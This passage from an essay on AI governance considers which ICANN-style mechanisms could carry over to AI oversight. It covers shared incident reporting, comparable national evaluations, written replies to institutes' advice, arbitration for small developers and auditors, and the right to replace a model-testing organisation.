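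### Parts that could move on their own

Some AI problems are coordination games, and voluntary bodies could handle those now. Developers and governments would all gain from a shared format for incident reports and from tests whose results are comparable across countries. Komaitis (2026) argues in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* for a network of national institutes whose evaluations other countries can compare and reproduce. He cites the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which has connected computer emergency teams since 1990 without giving them orders. He does not recommend recreating ICANN, because a few companies control most of AI's infrastructure.

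ICANN's duty to answer governments would also be useful in AI. If a national institute advised a developer to delay a model, the institute would have to give reasons for its advice, and the developer would have to reply in writing before release, giving reasons for any refusal. The .amazon case shows why both sides need to explain themselves. Secret findings could go in a confidential annex. The procedure would need a deadline of days, because ICANN's exchanges with governments have taken four to 19 months.

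Outside arbitration could protect a small developer or an auditor that a standards body had refused to recognise. This would matter if established companies ran the body. The arbitrators would need stronger powers than ICANN's arbitrators have, and the body should appoint them before the first dispute. Arbitration would help victims of an AI accident much less, and they would still need courts.

The power to move a function to another operator may be the most useful part to copy. The IETF can take its registries away from ICANN on six months' notice. Governments or developers could keep a similar right to replace the organisation that tests models, provided that the organisation didn't own the tests or the name under which it certified models. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes separating safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation, which would make replacement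 easier. Industry could pay for the infrastructure, but not for the specifications.

ICANN's Board can block any transfer of the naming work, but an AI tester should have no say in its own replacement. Replacing a tester would also require another organisation that could do the work. Few can yet test the most capable models, so the institutes that Komaitis wants would have to be built first.
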